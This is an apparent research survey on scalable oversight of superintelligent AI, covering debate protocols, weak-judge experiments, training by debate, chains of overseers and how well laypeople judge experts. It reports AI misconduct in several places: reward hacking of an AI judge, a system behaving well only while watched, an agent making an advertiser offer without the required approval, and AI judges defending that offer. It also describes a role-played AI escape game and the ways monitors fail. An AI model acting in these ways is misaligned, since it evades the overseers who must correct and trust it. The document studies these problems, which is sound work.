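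The standard illustration again uses primes. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Bob can quickly establish that x is not prime, because some tests show this without finding a factor. Alice says that x is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the range where one could lie and none in the upper half. One of her claims about the two halves is false, but Bob would have to find the factor to learn which, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for numbers this large. He has to guess, and guess again each time Alice halves the range. It takes about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number, so his chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Alice doesn't know where her error is either, but she can make the argument without knowing. The judge could test x directly in this case, but most questions have no such alternative.

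*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) responds by having Bob estimate the probability that each part of Alice's argument is true, instead of naming the false part. If an argument has 100 parts, and one is false but nobody can tell which, he can give each part 99%. To beat him, Alice has to pick a part where his estimate is wrong, and she can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the error is. If her conclusion needs every part to be true, Bob's estimates also count against it, because 100 independent claims at 99% each have only a 37% chance of all being true. The method works for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions still hold when such estimates are slightly wrong.

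Li and colleagues improved on this in October 2026 by letting Bob object to an argument because it is unstable. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob has a better than one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance by checking ten. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers meet the standard, a single bad one overturns the claim, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile.

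When each paper's correctness must also be argued, the process repeats. With five layers of 99 sub-claims, the bottom layer has about 9.5 billion questions. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of following a falsehood down at each layer, one run has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1,024) chance of catching Alice, so about 3,000 runs would catch her 95% of the time. This guarantee covers every individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can only query human judgment and observe the answers.

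This excludes any long argument in which every step has to be right. That hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof checker can check every step, but it matters more for a fifty-year birth policy that works only if twenty forecasts all come true, since people would have to judge each forecast. One might reasonably reject such a policy for that reason alone.

### Checkers who make mistakes

A debate ends in one small judgment, so a single mistake there can reverse the result. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They suggested a majority vote among several judges. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three hold the same false belief, the vote will not correct it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,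 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges in its debates were still wrong about two times in five.

A judge can also go wrong when nobody lies to it. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed. Between them, they revealed six pixels to a third program, the judge, which could not otherwise see the image. They could not lie about a pixel. The judge picked the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. Many of the dishonest program's wins came from choosing pixels that made a 4 look like a 9, or a 5 like an 8.

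*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can steer a judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is correct. A health minister might rightly conclude from a debate that a vaccine is safe, but come away with an exaggerated fear of a rival vaccine because of the true facts one side chose to mention. The rules reward each side for winning the question at hand and do not control what else the judge comes to believe.

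Wrong verdicts do more damage when a company uses debate to train a model. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct problems on which the best learner makes only d mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k if the judge gets k verdicts wrong. By contrast, in ordinary learning from labelled examples, the share of mistakes eventually settles near the share of wrong labels. The researchers also point out that an honest debater may have a winning strategy that no amount of training would find.

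One protection is to rely only on conclusions that would still hold if a few answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues proved that a single system can then convince a weak checker without an opponent, so there is no need to assume that two debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Suppose a conclusion rests on 100,000 human judgments and would stand even if 1% of them were wrong. In the simplest version of the method, the checker has to verify a modest multiple of 100 judgments. People can often make a conclusion this robust by rewording each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Spot checks are not enough if the conclusion depends on every answer.

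*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a method that allows for mistakes in the checking itself. A person reviews one claim by a language model, asking for details and checking them. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, but rejects it as soon as a check fails or the review time runs out.

To decide how many passes are enough, the person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose they carry out each check correctly with probability at least c, and a check carried out correctly passes a false claim with probability at most q. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and the person divides the score by that number after each pass. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, they accept the claim only when the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the score behaves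 like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, makes bets that are fair or worse, and cannot go into debt. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20.

This gives two guarantees.

- The probability of accepting a false claim stays below the chosen level, whatever the AI says and however it adapts its answers.
- The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chance that the AI answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly.

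More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail because someone makes a mistake.

The effect is severe in their example of a conference schedule. An AI says that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser has 100 requirements, such as that a keynote speaker must not be on a panel at the same time. If the schedule violates one requirement, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the violation. As with the insurer's sample of claims, an organiser who never makes a mistake therefore needs about 300 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. If she carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, she needs 332. A correct schedule must then pass all 332 checks, and its guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.9³³², or practically zero. To guarantee an 80% chance, she would have to make a mistake in fewer than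 about one check in 1,300.

She would do better to go through the list once, since 100 careful checks would settle the matter. Random checking is worthwhile when each check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the answer, as in Freivalds' test. Zhang and colleagues worked out a case with 20-by-20 tables, in which the reviewer should accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. Five rounds of the test met both targets. Four let through too many wrong products, and six gave right ones too many chances to fail. Multiplying the tables in full with the same total effort missed the 5% target, because one long calculation is easy to get wrong.

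Those results depend on assumed figures for how reliably people carry out checks of different difficulty. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the checker, with no human involved, and did not follow the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On a set of very hard exam questions, one checker accepted 32% of the wrong answers without any revision and only 25% of the right ones. It may have lacked the knowledge to ask about the parts that mattered, and a human overseeing a superintelligence could have the same problem.

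### Questions with no answer to check

All these guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments and attempts to learn someone's preferences, because no check on these has a known chance of exposing a wrong answer. "This policy would be good for families" is a contested judgment, although a debate or a series of checks can still test parts of the case for it.

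The theory of debate accounts for human judgment only by treating the judge's answers as correct by definition. Suppose a debate about the birth policy narrows to whether parents of two would rather have a larger flat or a shorter working week, and the judge says a larger flat. If most of those parents would choose the shorter week, the policy will give them the wrong thing even if every step of the debate is flawless. The judge would be guessing what the parents want, so it would be better to ask them. They can answer without following any of the argument that led to the question.

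Some disputes will not narrow to a question that anyone can answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for showing that a question cannot be settled in the time available, so that hard questions end in an admission of ignorance rather than a confident mistake. People would notice if the systems said they didn't know the answer to everything, but they might miss a case where both systems should have said so and neither did.

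## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems

The proofs about debate assume debaters who argue as well as possible and a judge who rarely gets a small question wrong. Researchers are testing how well ordinary judges supervise real AI systems. No superintelligence exists yet, so researchers must create a capability gap another way, and what an experiment can show about superintelligence depends on how they create it.

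### How researchers create a gap

The simplest way to make a judge weaker than the debaters is to hide information from him. Two debaters read a long story, and a judge who has not read it decides which of them is answering a question about it correctly. This tests whether debate can bring out evidence the judge lacks, which people overseeing a superintelligence would certainly need. The judge could have answered the question himself by reading the story, so the experiment does not test whether he can follow reasoning that is too hard for him.

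Researchers can also have a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. This is cheap enough to collect tens of thousands of judgments, and researchers can vary the gap in ability by changing the models. But the gaps are small, often no more than one generation of models. Both models have learned from much the same text, so the judge may share the stronger model's blind spots. It may also make mistakes that a person would not.

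A third option is to ask laypeople to judge an AI's answers to questions that require expertise. Researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the AI is more capable than the laypeople but less capable than the experts who know the right answers. It tests real human judgment, including people's tendency to favor answers that fit what they already believe. But a layperson could catch up with the AI by studying law or medicine for a few years, while perhaps no amount of study would let a person catch up with a superintelligence.

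With all three methods, someone has to know the right answer to score the judges. The experiments therefore cannot cover questions that no human can answer, which are the ones people would most want to ask a superintelligence. Success when the judge is slightly weaker than the system shows only that a method can work, while failure is a bad sign for larger differences in ability, unless stronger debaters would also give the judge better help.

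Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the early results as mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Debate worked better, and according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges when the text was hidden. But the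 same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Most of these studies made the adviser in consultancy argue for the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy may have done worse than it would have if the adviser had chosen its own side.

### Human judges

For their own study, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. One pair was about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy limited an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement in each pair and another argued for the false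 one, in three turns each of about 100 words.

The 507 human judges chose between the statements before and after reading the arguments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Among people who each read one debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which one copy of Claude argued for one of the statements, made people more confident but no more accurate.

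This is still weak oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, and the debates corrected misconceptions. But with so few judges, the final figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the debates may not have made the judges more accurate than a coin toss. If judges who were right 57.6% of the time made their mistakes independently, it would take a majority vote of about 115 of them to be right 95% of the time.

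Real judges often share the same misconceptions, but voting still helped. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers into group decisions, majority votes rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by each judge's confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A few minutes of discussion among the judges added nothing. Judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a useful guide. Overseers could act on the confident judgments and review the rest, though only 28% of judgments came from people who were at least 85% sure.

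The results for AI judges varied much more from one model to the next.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one debate each | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, confidence-weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
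| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Before the debates, most of the AI judges were much more accurate than the human judges, probably because their training data included the facts. To imitate human misconceptions, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. With these instructions, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but it hardly changed the accuracy of the other three leading models they tested.

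Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones. On panels of copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than the only judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. Forcing these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion clearly improved accuracy only on panels of seven that mixed models, raising it from 58.3% to 64.3%.

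Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges facts they lack, which would explain why people benefited more than models that already knew the facts. This is mildly encouraging, because human overseers of a superintelligence would also lack many facts. But the judges in this study did not have to follow long or difficult reasoning, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without expert review. In a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that judges' biases undermine debate (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

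### People checking an AI that is usually right

Outside a debate, someone overseeing a single system usually knows which answer it favours and that it is right more often than not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position. They asked 192 laypeople four two-choice questions each, about medicine, two areas of law, and an invented language called Lojban. People answered alone, then questioned a chatbot they knew to be right most of the time, and then answered again.

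People answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. But the researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's own first answer was right exactly 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better on average by always accepting that answer.

People avoided 72 of the chatbot's 192 wrong answers but failed to accept roughly 100 of its 576 right ones. These overseers did more harm than good if rejecting a right answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, but more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is twice as harmful. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so people's own judgment contributed little. In many of the others, people got it to contradict itself, which more capable systems will do less often.

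Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before they talked to the chatbot. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but not reliably better overall. This is modest evidence that reading arguments for both answers helps people reject a chatbot's wrong ones.

For a second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. That half scored 73%, compared with 74% for the other half. The freelancers were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. They seem to have treated support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion.

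Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, though two others did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that overseers should form their own view before they see the system's.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined Bowman's more hopeful 2022 results. On factual questions, people in that study were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering what they knew and accepting the chatbot's answer to everything else. That strategy works only while people know things the system does not.

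### AI critics and AI judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge. A stronger model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles all had answers that a computer can check. In the comparison without a critic, the solver argued for its own solution, so it never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

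In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding a critic improved the judge by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and rejecting wrong ones. The judges in the other two pairs did not improve. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

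Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts with only a solver, but in 16–31% with a critic added. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so with only five pairs Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effect of these two conditions from that of general ability.

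A superintelligent critic would easily be better than a human judge at spotting wrong answers. But the judge could check its criticism only if the debate narrowed to a step that a person can test. Otherwise, he could only decide whether to believe the critic.

A very weak judge may get more help from AI systems that cooperate than from systems that argue opposing sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. However, two systems that are trying to agree may settle on something false.

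### Training a model on a weaker judge's verdicts

Training tests a judge harder than a single debate does, because the model has many chances to learn what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces the people who rate a model's answers. *Reward hacking*, which Christiano and Hinton described in their lectures, is learning to get high marks without doing the task well.

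Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the fraction in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining fraction. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

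Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near that peak as training continued. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a company without the right answers could not tell when accuracy had started to fall.

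The critic could write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it soon won almost every debate, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will produce this sort of exploitation unless the rules prevent it. They also found it hard to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, even when they rewarded it for doing so.

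With an even weaker judge, the model without a critic learned to exploit the judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the lost accuracy. In another test, the solver was told to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because right answers won more often. This is a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to override than an aim the model has learned in training.

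The judge and the model it supervised came from the same family, but a person and a superintelligence would differ in far more ways. Kenton and colleagues reply that the comparison may still be good if developers use each generation of AI to judge the next.

### Chains of overseers

People might supervise an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which would supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's expected score is

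p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, p is ½. An overseer 400 points behind has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%, and one 800 points behind has about 1%.

A chain of overseers works only if every link does, so the probabilities multiply. Adding links makes each one more likely to succeed, but more of them must succeed. Suppose a game favours overseers enough that one succeeds 50% of the time when directly supervising a system 400 points above it in general ability. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game and succeeds 76% of the time, so both links succeed 0.76² = 58% of the time. With four links, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

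If the game does not favour overseers, a chain of them is less likely to succeed than one overseer. One overseer has a 9% chance of success across a 400-point gap. Splitting the gap into two equal steps raises the chance at each step to 24%, but the chance that both succeed is only 6%.

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games to find out which ones favour overseers. The games were debate, with the overseer as judge; Mafia, a party game about identifying a hidden enemy; a search for deliberate faults in computer programs; and a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from the company that built it. The researchers fitted curves showing how skill in each role rose with general ability, and used them to estimate how often the best possible chain of overseers would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for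 the fault search and 9.4% for the escape game, and they fell further for larger gaps.

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. A more hopeful finding was that better judges won more debates, while better debaters did not. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

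These figures are rough. Engels and colleagues ran only single links and calculated the chains from the curves, assuming that a failure at one link does not make failure at another more likely. Their measure of general ability came from a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. The models acted as adversaries only because the researchers told them to. But the estimates are so far below ordinary safety standards that these flaws may not matter much. US regulators require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. A chain that worked 99% of the time would still have about a 50% chance of failing at least once in 69 uses.

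In such a chain, people would directly supervise only the least capable AI. Whether this is still human oversight depends on whether their judgments reach the system at the top. Suppose a woman who speaks only English is buying a house from a man who speaks only Korean, through an English–French interpreter and a French–Korean one. She is still the buyer as long as her offers reach him and his replies reach her, even though she understands very little of what anyone says. If the French–Korean interpreter starts making his own deals, she may not notice, and will go on approving terms through the honest interpreter beside her even though her approval no longer affects the deal.

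She could protect herself by having somebody else translate the contract back into English. People could test a chain of AI overseers in a similar way, by planting errors in the top system's work and checking whether the overseers report them. They would also need to be able to stop the top system themselves, without relying on the models in between. Without these two safeguards, the AIs would be overseeing each other while people watched. With them, the arrangement is a form of human oversight, but a limited one, because people can plant only the kinds of error they understand.

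For the chain to work, the last overseer must also still pursue what the people at the start wanted. Engels and colleagues do not measure this, because they count a link as successful if the overseer wins its game.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

All these experiments relied on someone knowing the right answer, and in some subjects this is becoming harder to arrange. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search and software tools but no human hints, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

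The researchers at first thought the AI had got several more answers wrong. When they went through those answers with the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and the AI's answer was correct each time.

Errors like this are common in published physics tests too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined questions that AI models had apparently failed. On three tests drawn from public sources, they attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong official solutions, or right answers marked wrong because they were in a different form. The physicists re-examined only questions on which every attempt had seemed wrong, so they would have missed cases where the model's answer and the official solution contained the same mistake.

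The physicists who set Chandra's problems could see their errors once the AI's disagreement gave them a reason to look, so people could still oversee the AI on calculations of this kind. If a company had used the original solutions to train a model, it would have penalised the model for correct answers and rewarded it for repeating the physicists' mistakes.

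## What less able overseers achieve in practice

People have long directed experts whose work they could neither do nor check. A patient decides whether a surgeon will operate, a board can dismiss the engineer who runs its company, and a legislature can stop funding a space programme. This often works well, so a large difference in knowledge does not by itself make oversight ineffective. Whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence depends on why they work on people.

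### How laypeople judge experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe if he has no time to become an expert himself. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments, including how they answer each other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and licences
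- their interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, because he cannot tell whether most of the premises are true. He can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, but a well-coached witness can give the same impression. An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

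Agreement between experts adds evidence only when they are at least partly independent. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance she needs an operation, and a surgeon who is right 80% of the time says she does. The odds are now 4 to 1 that she needs it. If a second, equally good surgeon examines her independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If he repeats whatever the first surgeon says, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and a hundred more surgeons doing the same would not change them. Goldman's rule is that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

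Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can sometimes mark an expert's answers in a subject he doesn't understand, because many questions become easier with time. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a patient can tell that a treatment worked. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others. Track records are much less help with something like the fifty-year birth policy.

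A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that philosophers should give up the problem. Patients rarely face the problem alone. Medical boards license surgeons, colleagues see their work, and courts can make surgeons pay for negligence. A surgeon also shares most of her patients' basic motives. She knows what pain is like, wants to keep her job and stay out of prison, and would probably be horrified to kill somebody.

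The Theranos board shows how much these supports matter. The directors of the blood-testing company included two former US secretaries of state, but they failed to notice that its machines did not work as it claimed. Two young employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, understood the machines well enough to see the problem and cared enough about patients to alert regulators and a journalist. The directors had the power to stop the fraud, but they needed honest people who knew more than they did to expose it.

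### Which supports are missing with AI

Each of the main supports is weaker with a superintelligence.

| Support | With a surgeon | With a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Her past operations are good evidence about the next one | A new version may behave differently, and a system may behave well only while it expects people to be checking |
| Rival experts | Surgeons from other hospitals can examine the patient for themselves | Copies of a model share its mistakes, and models from other companies may share many of them |
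| Liability | She can lose her licence, her savings or her freedom | Courts can punish the company, but the system has nothing it must fear losing |
| Shared motives | She has a body, a family and a conscience | The system has such motives only if its builders manage to create them |

There is already evidence that rival models overlook the same mistakes. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a day's work in simulated organisations. In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station who has to move an advertiser's show but may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made the offer without approval on two of its three attempts.

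The researchers then asked five models, including Claude Fable 5.2 from a rival company, whether the agents had handled their days well, without giving them the list of things each agent had to do or avoid. Four of the five each objected to only 22–38% of the failed runs. On the two days with the unapproved offer, the models approved of the agent's work in all 30 readings, so a human manager would not have caught the problem by asking more than one of them. In 19 of those readings, the models mentioned the offer and defended it.

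### A person in charge of a superintelligence

The forum essay *What Success Might Look Like* gives an imagined example of how people could rebuild these supports. Alice is the chief executive of a company that maintains a superintelligence called SuperMind, and she cannot understand its research. Her assistant Bob, a copy of SuperMind, spends the night turning the research into models and demonstrations. She questions him about them for hours, and they settle on a few decisions for her to make.

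AIs from a different company check Bob's work and ask about his intentions. A human liaison officer, Charlie, also questions him. The essay concedes that Charlie could never catch an AI that was trying to deceive him. He has the role because the AIs want human approval, and what he approves of helps keep their values in line with people's as the world changes.

The essay's main advice is that Alice should talk to Bob about things she understands. It mentions a comedy sketch in which clients order an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent. The clients would have done better to explain what they wanted the drawing for. Alice is like a shopper who can't build a washing machine but can tell when hers doesn't work.

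This account explains well how a person could set a superintelligence's goals, but it is less convincing about how she would know it was pursuing them. Bob chooses what to show Alice, so if he wanted a particular decision, he could pick the demonstration most likely to produce it. She would depend on other AIs to expose him. The shopper also depends on others, since she can see a leak but relies on engineers to make sure the machine won't catch fire. Conitzer would add that some of the most important options might be impossible to describe in terms Alice understands.

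The essay openly assumes that people have solved the technical problems, including how to make AIs want honest feedback. It describes an arrangement worth aiming for, but people would need other evidence to know they had reached it. Even in that arrangement, Alice has to work hard. If everyone in her position stopped trying, the AIs would carry on well for a long time, but the essay predicts that the system would eventually fail.

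### Working with machines that do better alone

Alice directs SuperMind but leaves the work to it, whereas in most experiments people and an AI work on the same task. Researchers then compare their joint result with what each achieves alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

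On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI pair would beat about 74% of people working alone, but only about 41% of the better partner's solo results. Pairs tended to do worse than the better partner alone on tasks that required a decision, and better on tasks that involved creating something.

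Whether combining people with an AI helped depended most on which was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its score by 0.54 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that people could improve a superintelligence's decisions by reviewing them. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AIs were simple classifiers that could not discuss their answers.

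Margondai and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2024 study, in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The doctors gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, even though it scored 92% on its own.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should pay more attention to whether people learn from working with an AI. It also notes that human–AI combinations reliably do better when people and the AI judge separately and a formula merges their answers. This works because independent judges tend to make different mistakes.

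However, the formula will not keep people involved for long. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a person is right 60% of the time, independently. The odds of being right are 99 to 1 for the AI and only 1.5 to 1 for the person, so under the best formula one person can never overrule the AI. Twelve such people would all have to disagree with the AI for their answer to be more likely, because 1.5¹² is about 130, which is more than 99.

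### What people added to chess engines

Chess shows how a human partner's contribution can shrink over time. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

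In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. They were good at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that weak players with computers and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with computers and a worse method.

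So people could still help eight years after the machine had beaten the world champion. Their help has since lost most of its value as engines have improved. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A person who overrules a modern engine on his own judgment is far more likely to make a mistake than to correct one.

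But chess players never have to tell the engine what they want, because the rules define winning. The history of chess is therefore evidence against people being useful for checking a stronger system's answers, but it is weak evidence about whether they are useful for choosing its aims.

### Doctors and office workers

Medicine may be changing as chess did. In a 2025 study by Microsoft researchers, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 general doctors averaged 20%.

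Margondai and colleagues point out that the cases were unusually hard and that the doctors could not use search engines or ask colleagues, so the figures probably exaggerate the gap in ordinary practice. The figures also compare doctors with the AI, so they don't show what a doctor could add to it. She could help only when the AI was wrong and she could tell that it was.

People have a better chance at the office tasks in *CoworkerBench*, because these are technically easy. The difficult part is knowing whose approval to get and what to keep confidential. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same simulated days as the agents. People working alone met 39.6% of the requirements, and people with an AI assistant met about 20 percentage points more. GPT-6.2 Astra still did better on every kind of requirement than the participants did overall, when results with and without the assistant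 were pooled.

The comparison is unfair to people, who had to learn about an unfamiliar company while a clock ran at eight times normal speed. Even so, the average agent scored only one point higher than they did on discretion and fairness, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. On technical requirements, it scored 26 points higher. The agents were also unreliable. The best one completed 84% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three.

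People helped most before work began, when they decided what each agent must not do. The AI judges that defended the unapproved offer did not have those rules. People can write such rules for an office because they understand offices, but they would find it harder to write them for work no person has ever done.

### Keeping bad work from getting out

An overseer may be valuable just for stopping bad answers, even if she never improves a good one. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete social science studies using four datasets. When the AI ran everything, 72 of 100 studies had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that did not follow from the results. When a researcher had to approve the question, the method and the decision to publish, 16 of another 100 studies had one.

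In the second group, the researchers had also used fixed code to handle the data and statistics, instead of code the AI wrote for itself. A smaller experiment separated the effects of the two changes.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
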